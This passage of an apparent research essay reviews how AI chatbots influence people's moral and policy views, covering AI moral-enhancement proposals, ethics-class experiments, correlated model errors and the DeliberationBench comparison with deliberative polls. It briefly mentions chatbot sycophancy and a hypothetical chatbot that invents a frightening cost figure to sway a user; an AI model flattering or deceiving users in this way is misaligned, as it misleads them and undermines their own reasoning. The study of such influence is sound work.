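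Some of Lara and Deckers's discussion now looks dated. In 2019, they wrote that they knew of no computer more sensitive to people's moral interests than a deckchair. Lazar reports that current models are better than people, including philosophers, at identifying the morally relevant features of written cases. This finding doesn't show that the models care about anyone, but an assistant may not need to care to point out something the user has missed.

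Neutrality is a harder problem. An assistant that never gave an answer could still influence people through the questions it chose, which is one possible explanation for the brief change in values that Rahman and colleagues found.

*AI Moral Enhancement* (Gabriels and Volkman, 2023) proposes using several AI interlocutors, each trained in a different wisdom tradition. For example, someone could discuss a family quarrel with a Confucian adviser and then with a Stoic one. The user would know that each had a particular outlook and would have to weigh their arguments. But the advisers might differ less than their traditions do, since the models that Shi and Haupt asked to imitate philosophers understated how much the philosophers disagreed.

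In *Rage Against the Authority Machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai are more concerned with how people use an adviser than with how many advisers there are. In their example, Rahij could tell Sonja that it is raining, in which case she relies on his word, or he could point out of the window so that she sees for herself. They want AI advisers to do the equivalent of pointing, which they call inspiration rather than authority. Users who only follow instructions would be no better at making moral decisions without the adviser than they were before, and might become worse from lack of practice.

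One advantage of inspiration is that the adviser need not be reliable. If Rahij jokes that Sonja got the statistics wrong in her paper, she may check them against her data and find a real mistake. But moral questions often have no comparable test. An adviser can also mislead people by pointing only to evidence that favors one side.

Landes, Voinea and Uszkai define moral enhancement as an improvement in people's motives, particularly their willingness to put others' interests ahead of their own. Such motives are an important part of being a good person, but they are not enough, because generous people can still support a useless charity or misjudge what someone needs.

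*Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes a personalized adviser called iSAGE. It would learn from a person's writing, conversations about dilemmas and past behavior, and would track how their values changed. An environmentalist whose family lives far away could use it to see how she had previously balanced visits against the harm caused by flying. Giubilini and colleagues think the Socratic assistant overemphasizes logic and may give emotions too small a role.

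Knowing oneself better is an improvement by most process standards. But people have not always valued what they should. An adviser trained on a prejudiced person's record would learn the prejudice and might present it as part of who that person is.

Berber (2025), in *AI-Aided Moral Enhancement*, asks whether proposals for using AI to improve people morally would lead to better behavior, respect people's autonomy and preserve their moral skills. Berber concludes that no single type of proposal does all three, and notes that the proposals were still speculative. Each of the three criteria needs different evidence.

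| Proposal | What researchers would need to find |
|---|---|
| Socratic assistant | Users reason better about new cases without its help, and its questions don't push them towards one side |
| Advisers from several traditions | The advisers give genuinely different advice, and users come to understand traditions they don't share |
| Inspiration, not authority | Users act on better motives, and continue to do so after losing access |
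| Personalized adviser | It identifies values that users endorse after hearing criticism, not only those they acted on before |

The reflection chatbot that Li and colleagues tested is probably the closest thing to a Socratic assistant so far. But they measured its benefits shortly after people used it, so the results don't show that anyone acquired a lasting skill.

### How much does an ethics class achieve?

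It would be unfair to expect much more of an AI adviser than of a human teacher, and human moral education has a mixed record. Earlier studies found that professional ethicists behaved no better than other professors on many measures, including donating to charity and stealing library books.

In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) ran the first controlled experiment on whether ordinary philosophy classes change what students do outside them. They chose the ethics of eating meat partly because most philosophers who write about it agree that typical North Americans should eat less factory-farmed meat. That agreement gave them a content standard, although not everyone would accept it. Meat purchases are also easy to count.

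The experiment involved 1,332 students in four courses at the University of California, Riverside. One group read a ten-page essay arguing for vegetarianism and discussed it in class for 50 minutes. The control group did the same with an essay on giving to charity. Both groups could also watch a video. The researchers could not assign students entirely at random, but the two groups bought meat at almost the same rate beforehand.

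In a questionnaire sent about a week later, 43% of the meat-ethics group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat was unethical, compared with 29% of the control group (*d* = 0.35). The researchers also obtained 13,642 food purchase records for 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat-ethics group and stayed at 52% in the control group. Singer and Cokelet had predicted a fall, but Schwitzgebel had expected no detectable effect, so at least one researcher had no stake in finding one.

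Other results were less encouraging. Students also received $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant. Only a third used them, and in each group 10% of those who did chose something without meat. The charity essay argued against spending money on luxuries, yet students who read it were less likely to say they would avoid luxuries than students who read about meat.

It is also unclear why the students bought less meat. All the teaching assistants who led the meat discussions were vegetarians, and some told their students so. According to Scientific American, Schwitzgebel suspected that social influence mattered most and rational argument least, while the other two researchers thought reason might have played a larger part. So the class may have improved the students' behavior by a content standard without improving how they reached their views.

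*Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023) reports a second experiment by the same researchers, with 730 students whose teaching assistants had various diets. About half of the students watched a film with footage from factory farms before their discussion. The proportion of students who thought eating factory-farmed meat was unethical rose from 37% to 54%, and the film made no detectable difference. Opinions changed even among students whose teaching assistants had said they were not vegetarian. So neither the film nor a vegetarian teacher was necessary for the change, though classmates may still have influenced one another.

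Purchase records were available for only 113 of these students. The share of their larger purchases that contained meat fell from 51% to 42%, while it stayed about the same among 226 students who had not taken the courses.

The effect may not last. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe a study by Jalil and others in which 215 economics students learned about either economic inequality or the effects of meat on health and the climate. Among those who learned about meat, the share of meals containing it fell from about 58% to 54%, but it returned to roughly its original level by the end of the academic year.

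An AI adviser as effective as these classes would have only a modest effect on each person, but it could reach far more people than a teacher. To test Lara's claim that an assistant could outperform a human instructor, researchers could give students the same essay and randomly assign them to discuss it with a teacher or a Socratic chatbot. They would need to compare what the students bought over the following year and how well the students could explain the case for eating meat.

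## When is growing agreement a good sign?

Growing agreement is good evidence for a moral view when people reach the view independently, but weak evidence when they take it from the same source. After the classes on meat ethics, for instance, more students agreed that eating factory-farmed meat was unethical. Their agreement would count in favor of that view if each of them had weighed the arguments alone, but if most had followed a teaching assistant, it would mainly reflect the teaching assistant's opinion.

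### The case for welcoming agreement

Aristotle thought it could be just to wage war to capture slaves. Today slavery is illegal in every country, and hardly anyone regrets that people have come to agree about it.

In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, Huemer (2016) argues that such convergence supports moral realism. Slavery, torture, conquest and the exclusion of women from voting have all lost support. In 1800 there were no democracies by modern standards, and now about half of all countries are democratic. Huemer calls the common direction of these changes liberal, meaning toward treating people as moral equals, respecting their dignity and opposing needless violence and coercion.

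Huemer argues that genes cannot explain this trend, because attitudes to racial segregation in the United States changed within decades. He also argues that chance cannot easily explain why opinions on so many issues moved the same way in so many societies. He concludes that people have been slowly discovering moral truths, much as they discovered the age of the Earth. Astronomers in Egypt and Japan now agree on its age, although ancient Egyptians believed the Earth was the child of Sky and Moisture.

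Societies did not reach liberal values separately, which weakens this argument. Independence movements learned from one another, and governments negotiated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights together. Many countries also industrialized, which made wage labor a practical alternative to slavery. The number of countries that agree therefore makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Huemer could answer that copying explains why societies became alike, but not why they copied liberal values instead of the older ones.

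Huemer's explanation also depends on dissent, because in it, progress starts with reformers who are slightly less biased than the people around them. John Locke, for example, defended toleration for other religions but not for atheists, and later reformers went further. If everyone in Locke's England had taken their opinions from one moderate adviser, there might have been fewer reformers.

### The case for keeping dissent alive

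In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill gave two main reasons to value dissent. One is that the dissenters may be right. Every age has held opinions that later ages found absurd, and people usually trust the opinions of their own society. Mill remarked that the same causes that made someone an Anglican in London would have made them a Buddhist or a Confucian in Beijing.

His other reason applies even when the dissenters are wrong. People who never have to defend a true opinion forget the reasons for it and eventually much of its meaning. They hold it as "a dead dogma, not a living truth". In Hills's terms, they may still know that slavery is wrong but no longer understand why.

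Mill thought one could almost measure human well-being by the number of important truths that nobody disputes any more. But he thought agreement on an error was as dangerous as agreement on a truth was beneficial, and people who all agree have trouble telling whether they are right. If a society settles on a mistaken view before anyone notices the mistake, few people will be left to point it out.

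Mill was writing mainly about censorship, and chatbots do not forbid disagreement. Still, an objection that nobody believes any longer may go unheard, just as a banned one would. Mill wanted teachers to find a substitute for real opponents when none were left, and a chatbot could argue the other side whenever a student asked. But he also thought people needed to hear objections from those who really believed them. The models that understated how much philosophers disagree might be poor substitutes for real opponents.

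### Condorcet's theorem, and what correlation does to it

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published a theorem about when to trust a majority. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and each person is more likely than not to choose correctly. Suppose also that their judgements are independent, so one person's mistake doesn't make anyone else's more likely. Then the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows.

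If each person is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of three is right 65% of the time, in a group of 11 about 75%, and in a group of 101 about 98%. If each person is right only 40% of the time, larger groups are wrong more often, and the majority in a group of 101 is wrong about 98% of the time.

The theorem applies only to questions that have a correct answer, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, it does not require moral realism. The standard of correctness could be one that a society has set for itself, as long as it did so before the vote. If a question has no correct answer, as may be true of matters of taste, agreement cannot be evidence of correctness.

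Independence is a harder condition to meet. Jurors who never speak to one another will still make the same mistake if they all believe the same lying witness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a huge group can do no better than the facts its members share. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a version of the theorem with more realistic assumptions, in which large groups do better than small ones but never become infallible.

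A short calculation shows how much correlation costs. Suppose n people each estimate something, their errors all have variance v, and the errors of any two people have correlation r. The variance of the group's average is then

v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of m independent estimates would have variance v / m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number, which is how many independent judgements the n correlated ones are worth:

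m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 1,000 people and a correlation of 0.1, this is 1,000 / 100.9, or about 10.

| Correlation between errors | 10 people | 1,000 people | 1,000,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |

However many people there are, the effective number never exceeds 1/r, where r is the correlation between their errors. Agreement alone does not make a second opinion worthless, since two good doctors often agree because both are right.

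Even occasional copying produces a damaging correlation between people's judgments. Suppose 1,000 people consult the same adviser, and the adviser and each person judging alone are right 60% of the time. If each person copies the adviser at random a third of the time, the correlation between any two people's judgments is 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/9, and the effective number of independent judgments is about nine.

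This majority is right only about 60% of the time, while a majority of nine independent people would be right 73% of the time. When the adviser is wrong, only the two-thirds who judge alone can be right, and 60% of them are, which is 40% of the whole group. The majority is therefore almost always wrong when the adviser is. Without any copying, it would hardly ever be wrong. If people judging alone were right 80% of the time, the majority would usually be right even when the adviser was wrong.

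### A thousand users of a few similar models

People who use different chatbots get advice from different sources, but the models make many of the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as an error if it differed from the majority answer among 100 people.

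The nine models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so together the models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more models like them could never raise that number above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for equally accurate independent models. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. This is partly because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

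Neither study focused on moral questions, and some of the "errors" Kohli counted may have been defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence. Still, models from different companies also lean the same way on many moral dilemmas, so their moral errors probably aren't independent.

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on some kind of moral question with two possible answers that seemed equally likely beforehand. Its answer has an 80% chance of being right whether one person adopts it or a thousand do. If three independent advisers, each right 80% of the time, agreed on an answer, the chance would be more than 98%.

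The thousand people may all be right, and they may have been sensible to follow such a reliable model. But anyone who cites their agreement as further evidence is counting the model's judgement a thousand times. Agreement that people reached before they consulted a chatbot, such as the agreement that slavery is wrong, is still as much evidence as it was before.

### Are chatbots any different from textbooks and scripture?

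People took moral views from shared sources long before chatbots existed. Huemer admits that most of us think slavery is wrong because someone taught us that it is, but argues that this belief can still be knowledge if our culture reached it by a reliable process. Similarly, most people know that the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, though few could explain how scientists worked it out.

This is a good reply to the view that relying on a shared source is always a mistake, but it does not make the users' agreement new evidence. A million pupils who learn the Earth's age from one textbook add no evidence beyond the measurements the textbook relies on. A chatbot's moral answers come from its training text, its raters' preferences and its maker's policies, and it is far from clear that this process reliably leads to moral truths.

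Textbooks and scriptures differ between countries and faiths, so people in London and Beijing could notice that they disagreed and ask why. If both relied on similar AI models, their moral views would depend less on where they were born, but they would have fewer chances to discover a shared mistake.

A model learns from millions of authors. If they judged independently and the model combined their judgements well, its answers could be better than almost any single person's. That would be a reason to trust the model, but users who adopted its answers would add no further evidence, just as reading a poll aloud to a thousand people does not enlarge the sample. In practice, though, the authors influenced one another, and models mention many of the less common human values too rarely.

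### Shared arguments and shared verdicts

The independence argument is much weaker if people check a chatbot's arguments for themselves. When a thousand mathematicians check the same proof and accept it, their agreement is strong evidence even though the proof came from one author, because any of them might have found a mistake. Deliberation can work similarly, since it gives each person more sources of information even as it makes different people's sources more alike.

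Some evidence suggests that people use the information a chatbot gives them. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,510 Americans faced decisions such as forecasting a company's earnings or dividing money with a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, then made some of the decisions after talking with an AI and others without it. The conversations narrowed the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of the gap without AI. This narrowing did not differ significantly between moral decisions and the rest.

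The gap narrowed even though the AI gave people more arguments for their own leaning than against it. Of the 249 experts surveyed, 82% had expected the gap to widen. The conversations also made people 0.12 standard deviations more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. The gap narrowed more when the AI stated more facts and gave a larger share of opposing arguments. A version told to be more supportive of people's leanings did not narrow it significantly.

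These results are consistent with people learning from the content of the conversations. But the researchers did not randomly assign how many facts the AI stated, and the moral decisions had no correct answer to check the convergence against. Two people who end up giving a stranger similar amounts may have weighed the same good reason or accepted the same suggestion.

Other experiments give less reason to think that people check moral arguments. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* found that advice influenced people as much without reasons as with them. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), 165 people judged moral dilemmas after seeing answers that went against generally accepted moral norms. An AI that explained these answers swayed people about as much as a human majority did. Evidently, an explanation can sway people even when they don't examine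 it closely.

Agreement that comes from shared arguments is good evidence only if people would have rejected bad arguments. But even careful people can assess only the considerations they know about. A one-sided moral argument may look complete, whereas a mathematician can find a missing step in a proof. If a chatbot never mentions how a decision affects some group, a thousand thoughtful users could all overlook that group.

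### Which differences are worth keeping?

Some moral differences result only from error. If two people disagree about assisted dying only because one of them has the wrong figures on how often safeguards fail, nothing of value is lost when a chatbot corrects the figures. The same is true when someone condemns a stranger for something they excuse in a friend and then notices that the cases are alike.

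Other differences arise because people give different weight to things that are all worth caring about. One sister may move abroad for her career while another stays near their parents, and neither has to think the other is wrong. If everyone came to weigh work and family the same way, fewer people would live in the way that suits them, even if the shared weighting was reasonable.

People disagree about which moral differences are reasonable and which are errors. Someone who thinks that every moral question has one right answer will count more differences as errors than someone who thinks that several rankings of values can be reasonable. The disputes that matter most to people are often the hardest to classify. Many opponents of abortion, for example, do not consider support for it a reasonable way of weighing values, and many supporters think the same of opposition. Asking a chatbot to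 classify these differences would not help much, because its own influence on such judgements is in question.

Agreement can also be useful when it isn't evidence that a view is correct. A country needs one law on assisted dying even if several views of it are reasonable, and people may accept that law while still disagreeing about whether assisted dying is moral.

Mill's argument implies that even some mistaken opinions are worth keeping, because answering them reminds other people why those opinions are wrong. But the people who benefit from hearing an error are often not the ones who suffer from it. Nobody should have to remain a slave so that others can stay practised at explaining why slavery is wrong. It is enough to know the arguments that slaveholders once found convincing, even if nobody still believes them.

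## Do chatbots move people the way careful public deliberation does?

Chatbots move people's average views on public policy in roughly the same direction as careful public deliberation does, but they do not seem to bring opponents closer together, as deliberation often does. The evidence comes from a benchmark meant to distinguish good influence from bad. Whether it can do so depends on how much we can learn about an influence from the views people end up with.

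### Why take a deliberative poll as the standard?

People disagree about which views are better, so in *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) judge a chatbot's influence by comparing it with the influence of a process that people on all sides might accept as fair. If the chatbot moves people in the same way, the researchers count this as initial evidence that its influence is desirable.

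Careful public deliberation here means the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organizers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefings and assign them at random to small moderated groups to discuss specific proposals. The groups then put questions to experts who disagree with one another. Finally, everyone answers the survey again in private. Nobody votes or tries to reach a joint decision, which reduces the pressure to go along with the group.

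*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes one such poll, America in One Room. In September 2019, 523 registered voters spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing 47 proposals in groups of about 13. Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%, and Republican support for protecting immigrants brought to the country illegally as children rose from 36% to 61%. A control group of 844 people, who only answered the surveys, changed very little. The parties moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals that had sharply divided them beforehand, according to Stanford News (2021).

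Hewitt and colleagues chose deliberative polls because they seem to avoid the main dangers of persuasion. The organizers don't have to decide which way opinion should move, so the process doesn't obviously favor one party. Participants learn facts and hear from people who disagree with them, which should bring their views closer to the truth. They also change their minds mainly for reasons they accept, so they keep control of their own opinions.

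### What happened when people talked with chatbots

The researchers took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. Some were about taxes, benefits, voting and energy. More than half were about how AI chatbots should behave, such as whether they should refuse romantic relationships with users. These came from a forum run with Meta, which makes one of the models in the experiment.

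The 4,088 American participants rated the proposals on one topic from 0 to 10, talked with a chatbot and rated them again. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three-quarters of the participants discussed their topic for about ten minutes, and the control group talked about travel. The researchers didn't tell the models to persuade anyone, so the conversations were closer to ordinary use than those in most persuasion studies.

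About 44% of the people who discussed their topic said the conversation had changed their views. For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change with the change in the original poll. The two sets of changes were correlated for the political proposals (p = 0.02) and for those about AI (p = 0.01). These low p-values mean that correlations at least this strong would be unlikely if the changes were unrelated, but they don't measure how strong the correlations are.

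The positive correlation means that the proposals that gained most in the polls tended to gain most with the chatbots. It also doesn't mean that views moved the same way on every proposal. Suppose a poll changes average support for three proposals by −1, 0 and +1 points, while a chatbot changes it by +1, +2 and +3. The correlation is perfect, but the first proposal lost support in the poll and gained support with the chatbot.

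In the control group, the changes were not significantly correlated with those in the polls (p = 0.46 and p = 0.26). Hewitt and colleagues conclude that the resemblance came from discussing the topic, rather than from using a chatbot or thinking about the questions alone. They are probably right, but the control group had only about 85 people per topic, compared with about 255 in the discussion group, so its averages were less precise and a correlation would have been harder to detect.

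The researchers found no robust differences between the models' effects on opinion. The six models differed significantly only on emissions targets, and that difference was no longer significant after a correction for testing 12 topics. Participants did find DeepSeek's model accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and they rated GPT-5 lower than the others on most of these measures. So how much people like a chatbot may have little to do with how it influences them.

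In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, an essay about the project, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt call the similarity between models encouraging. It is less encouraging for anyone worried about homogenization. But the experiment could have missed moderate differences between models, because only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model.

### The averages matched, but the spread did not

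Deliberation and chatbots had different effects on how far apart people's views were. The table shows the changes in points on the 0-to-10 scale.

| | Deliberative polls | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | −0.13 | +0.11 (political proposals), +0.10 (AI proposals) |
| Gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican | −0.31 | +0.03 |

The increase in spread after talking with a chatbot was statistically significant, but it did not differ significantly from the change in the control group (p = 0.07), so some of it may not have come from discussing the topic. The small increase in the gap between the parties could easily be due to chance (p = 0.71). The experiment therefore provides no evidence that these conversations made people more alike, and only weak evidence that they drove people apart. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may be one reason the chatbots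 did not narrow differences, but they didn't test this.

Other experiments suggest that chatbots can narrow differences when they expose people to opposing views. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), people who argued for their own view against an AI opponent ended up with less polarized opinions than people who wrote an essay without AI (*d* = 0.43). The effect was smaller when people had to argue against their own view while the AI defended it. They seem to have been less willing to reconsider after a knowledgeable chatbot had argued their case eloquently.

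*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) tested chatbots that defied party stereotypes by disagreeing with participants from the same party or agreeing with participants from the other party. These conversations reduced polarization, so an opponent may not have to argue with people to bring them closer. Li and colleagues found that any discussion between people brought the most extreme opinions in a group closer together, and that these opinions moved closest when the members had first reflected with a chatbot.

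Good deliberation can widen differences of opinion as well as narrow them, though, so narrower differences are not a sign of it. Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions?*, argue that careful discussion should bring people closer to the views they would hold with unlimited information and time to think. Whether this narrows or widens the spread of opinion depends on what has kept people from those views. People who mostly talk to their own side may have become too extreme, and discussion should moderate them. People who have never thought about an issue tend to stay near the middle, and discussion should move some of them away from it. Someone who rates a wealth tax 5 out of 10 without knowing what it would do might rate it 2 or 8 once she knows. If many people do the same, the spread increases even though each person's opinion fits their own values better.

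The same researchers examined 21 deliberative polls, in which small groups had discussed 139 issues. The spread within a group fell in 59.5% of cases, only somewhat more often than it rose. The average fall was 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 10, the same as the figure in the table. This is very small, equivalent to about two people in a group of 20 each moving one point closer to the average. Even good deliberation hardly homogenizes people's views, and a similarly small increase in spread is not much of a reason to fault the chatbots.

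### Does moving in the same direction make an influence good?

The argument behind the benchmark is that deliberative polls change people's minds mostly for the better and chatbots change them in similar directions, so the chatbots' influence is probably good too. Kroner Dale and colleagues acknowledge that the claim about polls is an assumption. Even if it is true, the conclusion about chatbots might not be, because a bad influence can lead people to the same opinion as a good one.

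Suppose Nadia takes part in a deliberative poll about free buses. She hears from a budget expert and from a man who depends on home care, and her support falls by two points. Or suppose she only talks with a chatbot, which makes up a frightening cost figure, and her support falls by the same amount. The benchmark would treat these changes as identical. Its designers recognize this problem. Hewitt and colleagues warn that similar outcomes can have different causes, and Kroner Dale and colleagues add that a model could move people in the "right" direction with faulty or one-sided arguments. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) similarly acknowledges that a change in belief may reflect both persuasion and manipulation.

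Researchers disagree about which part of a deliberative poll changes people's minds. Fishkin and colleagues report that people who received only the information in earlier polls changed their opinions little or not at all. But Goodin and Niemeyer (2003), in *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, studied a citizens' jury, a smaller panel, on an Australian environmental issue and found that jurors' attitudes changed more while they were taking in information than during the formal discussion.

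If deliberation changes people's views mainly through information and private reflection, a chatbot that describes both sides fairly might be a reasonable substitute, but it is a poor one if contact with other participants matters most. Larry Diamond, who helped organize America in One Room, told Stanford News that participants "began to see one another as human beings", and that this was where their empathy came from. A chatbot can tell a user that a policy would hurt someone, but the user doesn't meet that person.

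The polls may also be biased. Somebody has to choose the facts in the briefings and the experts on the panels, and Hewitt and colleagues accept that nobody can do this from a completely neutral position. In *Is Deliberation Neutral?*, Gastil, Bacci and Dollinger (2010) looked for a consistent lean in earlier deliberative polls. They had people rate the values expressed by 65 survey statements on which opinion had changed significantly. (These are not the 65 proposals in the benchmark.)

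The researchers found no overall movement to the left or right. But participants tended to move towards cosmopolitan statements, which favor cooperation across borders, and showed weaker signs of moving towards equality and collective responsibility. These results are only suggestive, because the sample was small and left out every statement on which opinion had stayed the same. The researchers did not find the cosmopolitan trend troubling, since deliberation is supposed to broaden people's perspectives.

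It matters for the benchmark, however, because a chatbot with the same lean would score well without helping anyone deliberate. This could well happen, since GPT-4 showed a similar lean when it rewrote people's comments on same-sex marriage and Islam. The people who write briefings and the people who write most of a model's training text may share an outlook. A correlation between the two influences would then reflect that outlook more than the quality of anyone's reasoning.

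Polls also go out of date. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed since 2019, although America in One Room produced some of its most striking changes in opinion on that issue. The effects of a poll may not last either. PolicyEd (2022) reports that participants in that event moderated their attitudes in the short run, and it asks students why they later returned to their old views. A chatbot could therefore match an opinion that people held only briefly.

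All the data come from Americans, and the ideal of deliberation behind them comes from Western liberal democracy. Hewitt and colleagues point out that other traditions, such as Confucian ones, may have a different idea of desirable influence. Polls from other countries could show whether the results hold elsewhere, but people who reject the ideal would still have no reason to judge chatbots by it.

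The benchmark has a more basic limit as evidence about moral views because its proposals concern policies. If polls and chatbots correct the same mistakes about whether people given $1,000 a month would stop working, they will move opinion the same way without changing anyone's values. The benchmark has no cases like that of the colleague who calls in sick, where the question is mainly how to judge a person.

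### A warning light more than a certificate

The benchmark's designers would treat a correlation near zero, or a negative one, as a reason to investigate. Even then, a chatbot might have moved people away from the poll's result because it gave them better information. The designers don't regard a perfect correlation as ideal, and they don't want companies to train models to match the polls. They would worry most about differences that benefited the company that made the model.

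This use is sensible because a model that regularly moved people in the opposite direction from deliberative polls would deserve a closer look, even if one doubts the polls. A model that passed this test could still mislead its users, so Kroner Dale and colleagues want other tests alongside it, such as whether a model makes people's factual beliefs more accurate.

Testing every new model on thousands of people would be expensive, so one plan is to use simulated users and recruit real people only when a simulation gives an unusual result. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compared AI-simulated citizens with participants in a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll about whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. The simulated citizens did not reproduce the real participants' starting opinions or how those opinions changed, even when the researchers built them from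 real people's survey answers. Simulating a chat with one user may be easier than simulating a public debate, but a simulation that is wrong about how people change their minds could easily miss a harmful model.

### Do people change places?

Average shifts and spread both miss what happened in Case C of the five-person example, where people only changed places. *Beyond Polarization* calls this kind of change opinion mixing and measures it with Kendall's rank correlation, written τ (tau). To calculate it, take every possible pair of people and check whether the one who gave the higher rating before still gives the higher rating afterwards:

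τ = (pairs that keep their order − pairs that swap) / all pairs

τ is 1 if nobody changes places and −1 if every pair swaps. Five people make ten pairs. In Case C, five pairs swap (Ann and Ben, Ann and Dee, Ann and Eli, Cai and Dee, and Cai and Eli) and five keep their order, so τ is (5 − 5) / 10 = 0. In Cases A and B, all ten keep their order, so τ is 1.

The researchers also measured the percentage change in variance. In addition, they measured softening, the tendency of people with high ratings to come down and people with low ratings to go up. They define it as the correlation between people's first ratings and the change in their ratings, with the sign reversed.

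| | Change in variance | Softening | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: everyone moves up two points | 0% | Undefined | 1 |
| Case B: everyone moves halfway to the mean | −75% | 1 | 1 |
| Case C: people change places | 0% | 0.72 | 0 |

Softening is undefined in Case A because everyone moves by the same amount, so the changes can't be correlated with anything.

The researchers calculated these figures for two large online deliberative polls that Stanford ran with Meta. The 2022 poll covered 32 countries and was about bullying and safety in virtual reality. The 2023 poll covered four countries and was about generative AI, and its American participants supplied the AI results in DeliberationBench. In both polls, a randomly assigned control group answered the same surveys twice without reading the briefings or joining a discussion. The table gives the result for the median question, except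 in the third row.

| | 2022, deliberated (6,342 people) | 2022, control (6,101) | 2023, deliberated (1,529) | 2023, control (1,094) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's τ | 0.248 | 0.296 | 0.327 | 0.385 |
| Change in variance | −4.0% | −6.8% | −9.3% | −5.8% |
| Questions on which variance rose | 28 of 71 | 2 of 71 | 4 of 44 | 1 of 44 |
| Softening | 0.591 | 0.582 | 0.564 | 0.526 |

People who deliberated changed places more than the control group on 69 of the 71 questions in 2022 and on 41 of the 44 in 2023. But deliberation swapped only two or three more pairs in every hundred. About 62% of pairs kept their order among people who deliberated (τ = 0.248), compared with about 65% in the control group (τ = 0.296).

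Measuring homogenization requires a control group, because views in the control groups also became slightly more alike on almost every question, even though these people only answered a survey twice. In 2023 the variance fell by 9.3% among people who deliberated and by 5.8% among those who didn't, so more than half of the drop might have happened anyway. In 2022 people who deliberated ended up slightly less alike than the control group on the typical question, and deliberation increased disagreement on 28 questions.

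The researchers take the extra swapping of places as a sign that participants reconsidered the question instead of just conforming. If people only drift towards the group's average, or only become more extreme, they stay in the same order from most opposed to most supportive. They swap places when, for example, a skeptic hears a good argument and becomes a supporter while a supporter hears an objection and has doubts.

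That is plausible, but random answers produce swapping too. If everyone answered both surveys at random, τ would be about 0, and the group would look exceptionally thoughtful by this measure. The softening score would be about 0.71, higher than any in the polls. Control groups are therefore essential, and their low values of τ suggest that much of the movement in these surveys is ordinary inconsistency. Even a comparison with a control group can't fully separate deliberation from inconsistency, because four sessions on the rules of virtual reality could leave some people less sure what they think, and people who are unsure give less consistent answers.

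People can also swap positions because of influences that have nothing to do with good reasons. The persuasive chatbot in the Hong Kong experiment argued against each person's initial position. If it moved one person from 4 to 6 and another from 6 to 4, they would swap places only because it pushed them in opposite directions.

A τ of 1 is also possible when people have thought about the issue. If everyone in Nadia's city learned what free buses would cost and lowered their rating by two points, they would all have reconsidered for the same good reason, but the order of their ratings would stay the same.

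## What study could tell the three answers apart?

Researchers could tell improvement, homogenization and shift apart by randomly assigning people to chatbots with different moral leanings for several months and measuring much more than their average opinion. Nobody seems to have run such a study yet, though shorter experiments have tested most of its components.

### What each answer predicts

The table compares people who use a chatbot with people who don't. Improvement here means improvement by a process standard.

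| Test | Improvement | Homogenization | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average view | May move or stay the same | May move or stay the same | Usually moves |
| Spread | May rise or fall | Falls | Doesn't fall |
| Which model people used | Makes little difference once they have heard both sides | Makes little difference if the models lean the same way; otherwise users split into camps | Determines which way views move |
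| New cases | People judge them with good reasons | Verdicts become more alike | Little change, or the same verdict whether or not it fits |
| Factual knowledge | Rises | No prediction | Need not rise |
| Stating the opposing case | People get better at it | No prediction | People get no better at it |
| Learning how the chatbot was instructed | Most people keep their new view | No prediction | Many people drop it |
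| Months later | The view and the reasons for it remain | Spread is still lower | The view fades, or remains without the reasons |
| Costly behavior | Changes to match the new view | Choices become more alike | Changes little, or changes without a change of view |

Only the spread of people's views shows whether they have homogenized. The other tests help show how deep any narrowing is and whether it is welcome. To support a claim of improvement, the same people must show most of the results in the improvement column, because each result alone could occur without improvement. For example, people can learn many true facts from a one-sided source, and a mistaken conclusion can last for years.

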